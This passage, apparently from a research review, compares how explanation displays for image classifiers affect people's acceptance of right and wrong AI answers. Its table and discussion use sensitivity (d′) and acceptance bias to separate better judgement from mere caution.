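In the experiments with birds and with scores, half of the answers were wrong and people tended to accept too many, so extra caution alone can raise accuracy. The rates for right and wrong answers show how much of each gain came from better judgement. In the table below, d′ is sensitivity and c is acceptance bias, which is negative when people lean towards accepting. The figures for scores leave out people who said they were unsure.

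| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Birds** | | | | |
| No explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Matched patches, CHM-Corr | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| Matched patches, EMD-Corr | 84.9% | 49.7% | 1.04 | −0.51 |
| Similar photographs, no patches | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| **Scores, image hidden** | | | | |
| Explanation only | 84.9% | 67.4% | 0.58 | −0.74 |
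| With combined score | 90.4% | 49.6% | 1.31 | −0.65 |
| With random score | 79.4% | 60.3% | 0.56 | −0.54 |

The combined score clearly improved judgement. Sensitivity more than doubled, while people's general readiness to accept answers changed little. He and colleagues also showed some people a random number, presented the same way. These people accepted fewer wrong answers too, but they rejected more right ones, and their sensitivity did not improve. Measuring only over-reliance would therefore have made the random number look helpful.

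Matched patches had an effect closer to that of the random number. People shown EMD-Corr were simply more cautious than those shown no explanation. With CHM-Corr, sensitivity was slightly higher, but caution alone would account for more than half of the 4.2-point gain in accuracy. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that people may have doubted the label because some boxes marked background or uninformative patches.

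Similar photographs without patches produced the highest d′ for birds, but people who saw them also accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels. That d′ is weak evidence because the photographs came from another classifier that made different errors. Similar photographs also did not improve sensitivity in the earlier experiment with dogs.

Highlighting the path through large mazes probably improved people's judgement, since they became more accurate overall even though the AI was right 80% of the time. Cognitive forcing seems mainly to make people more cautious, and Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that adding a heatmap to a written explanation may do the same.

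Extra caution is still worthwhile when wrong answers have serious consequences. At CHM-Corr's normal accuracy of 83%, showing its matched patches would do more good than harm if accepting a wrong label were at least 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one.
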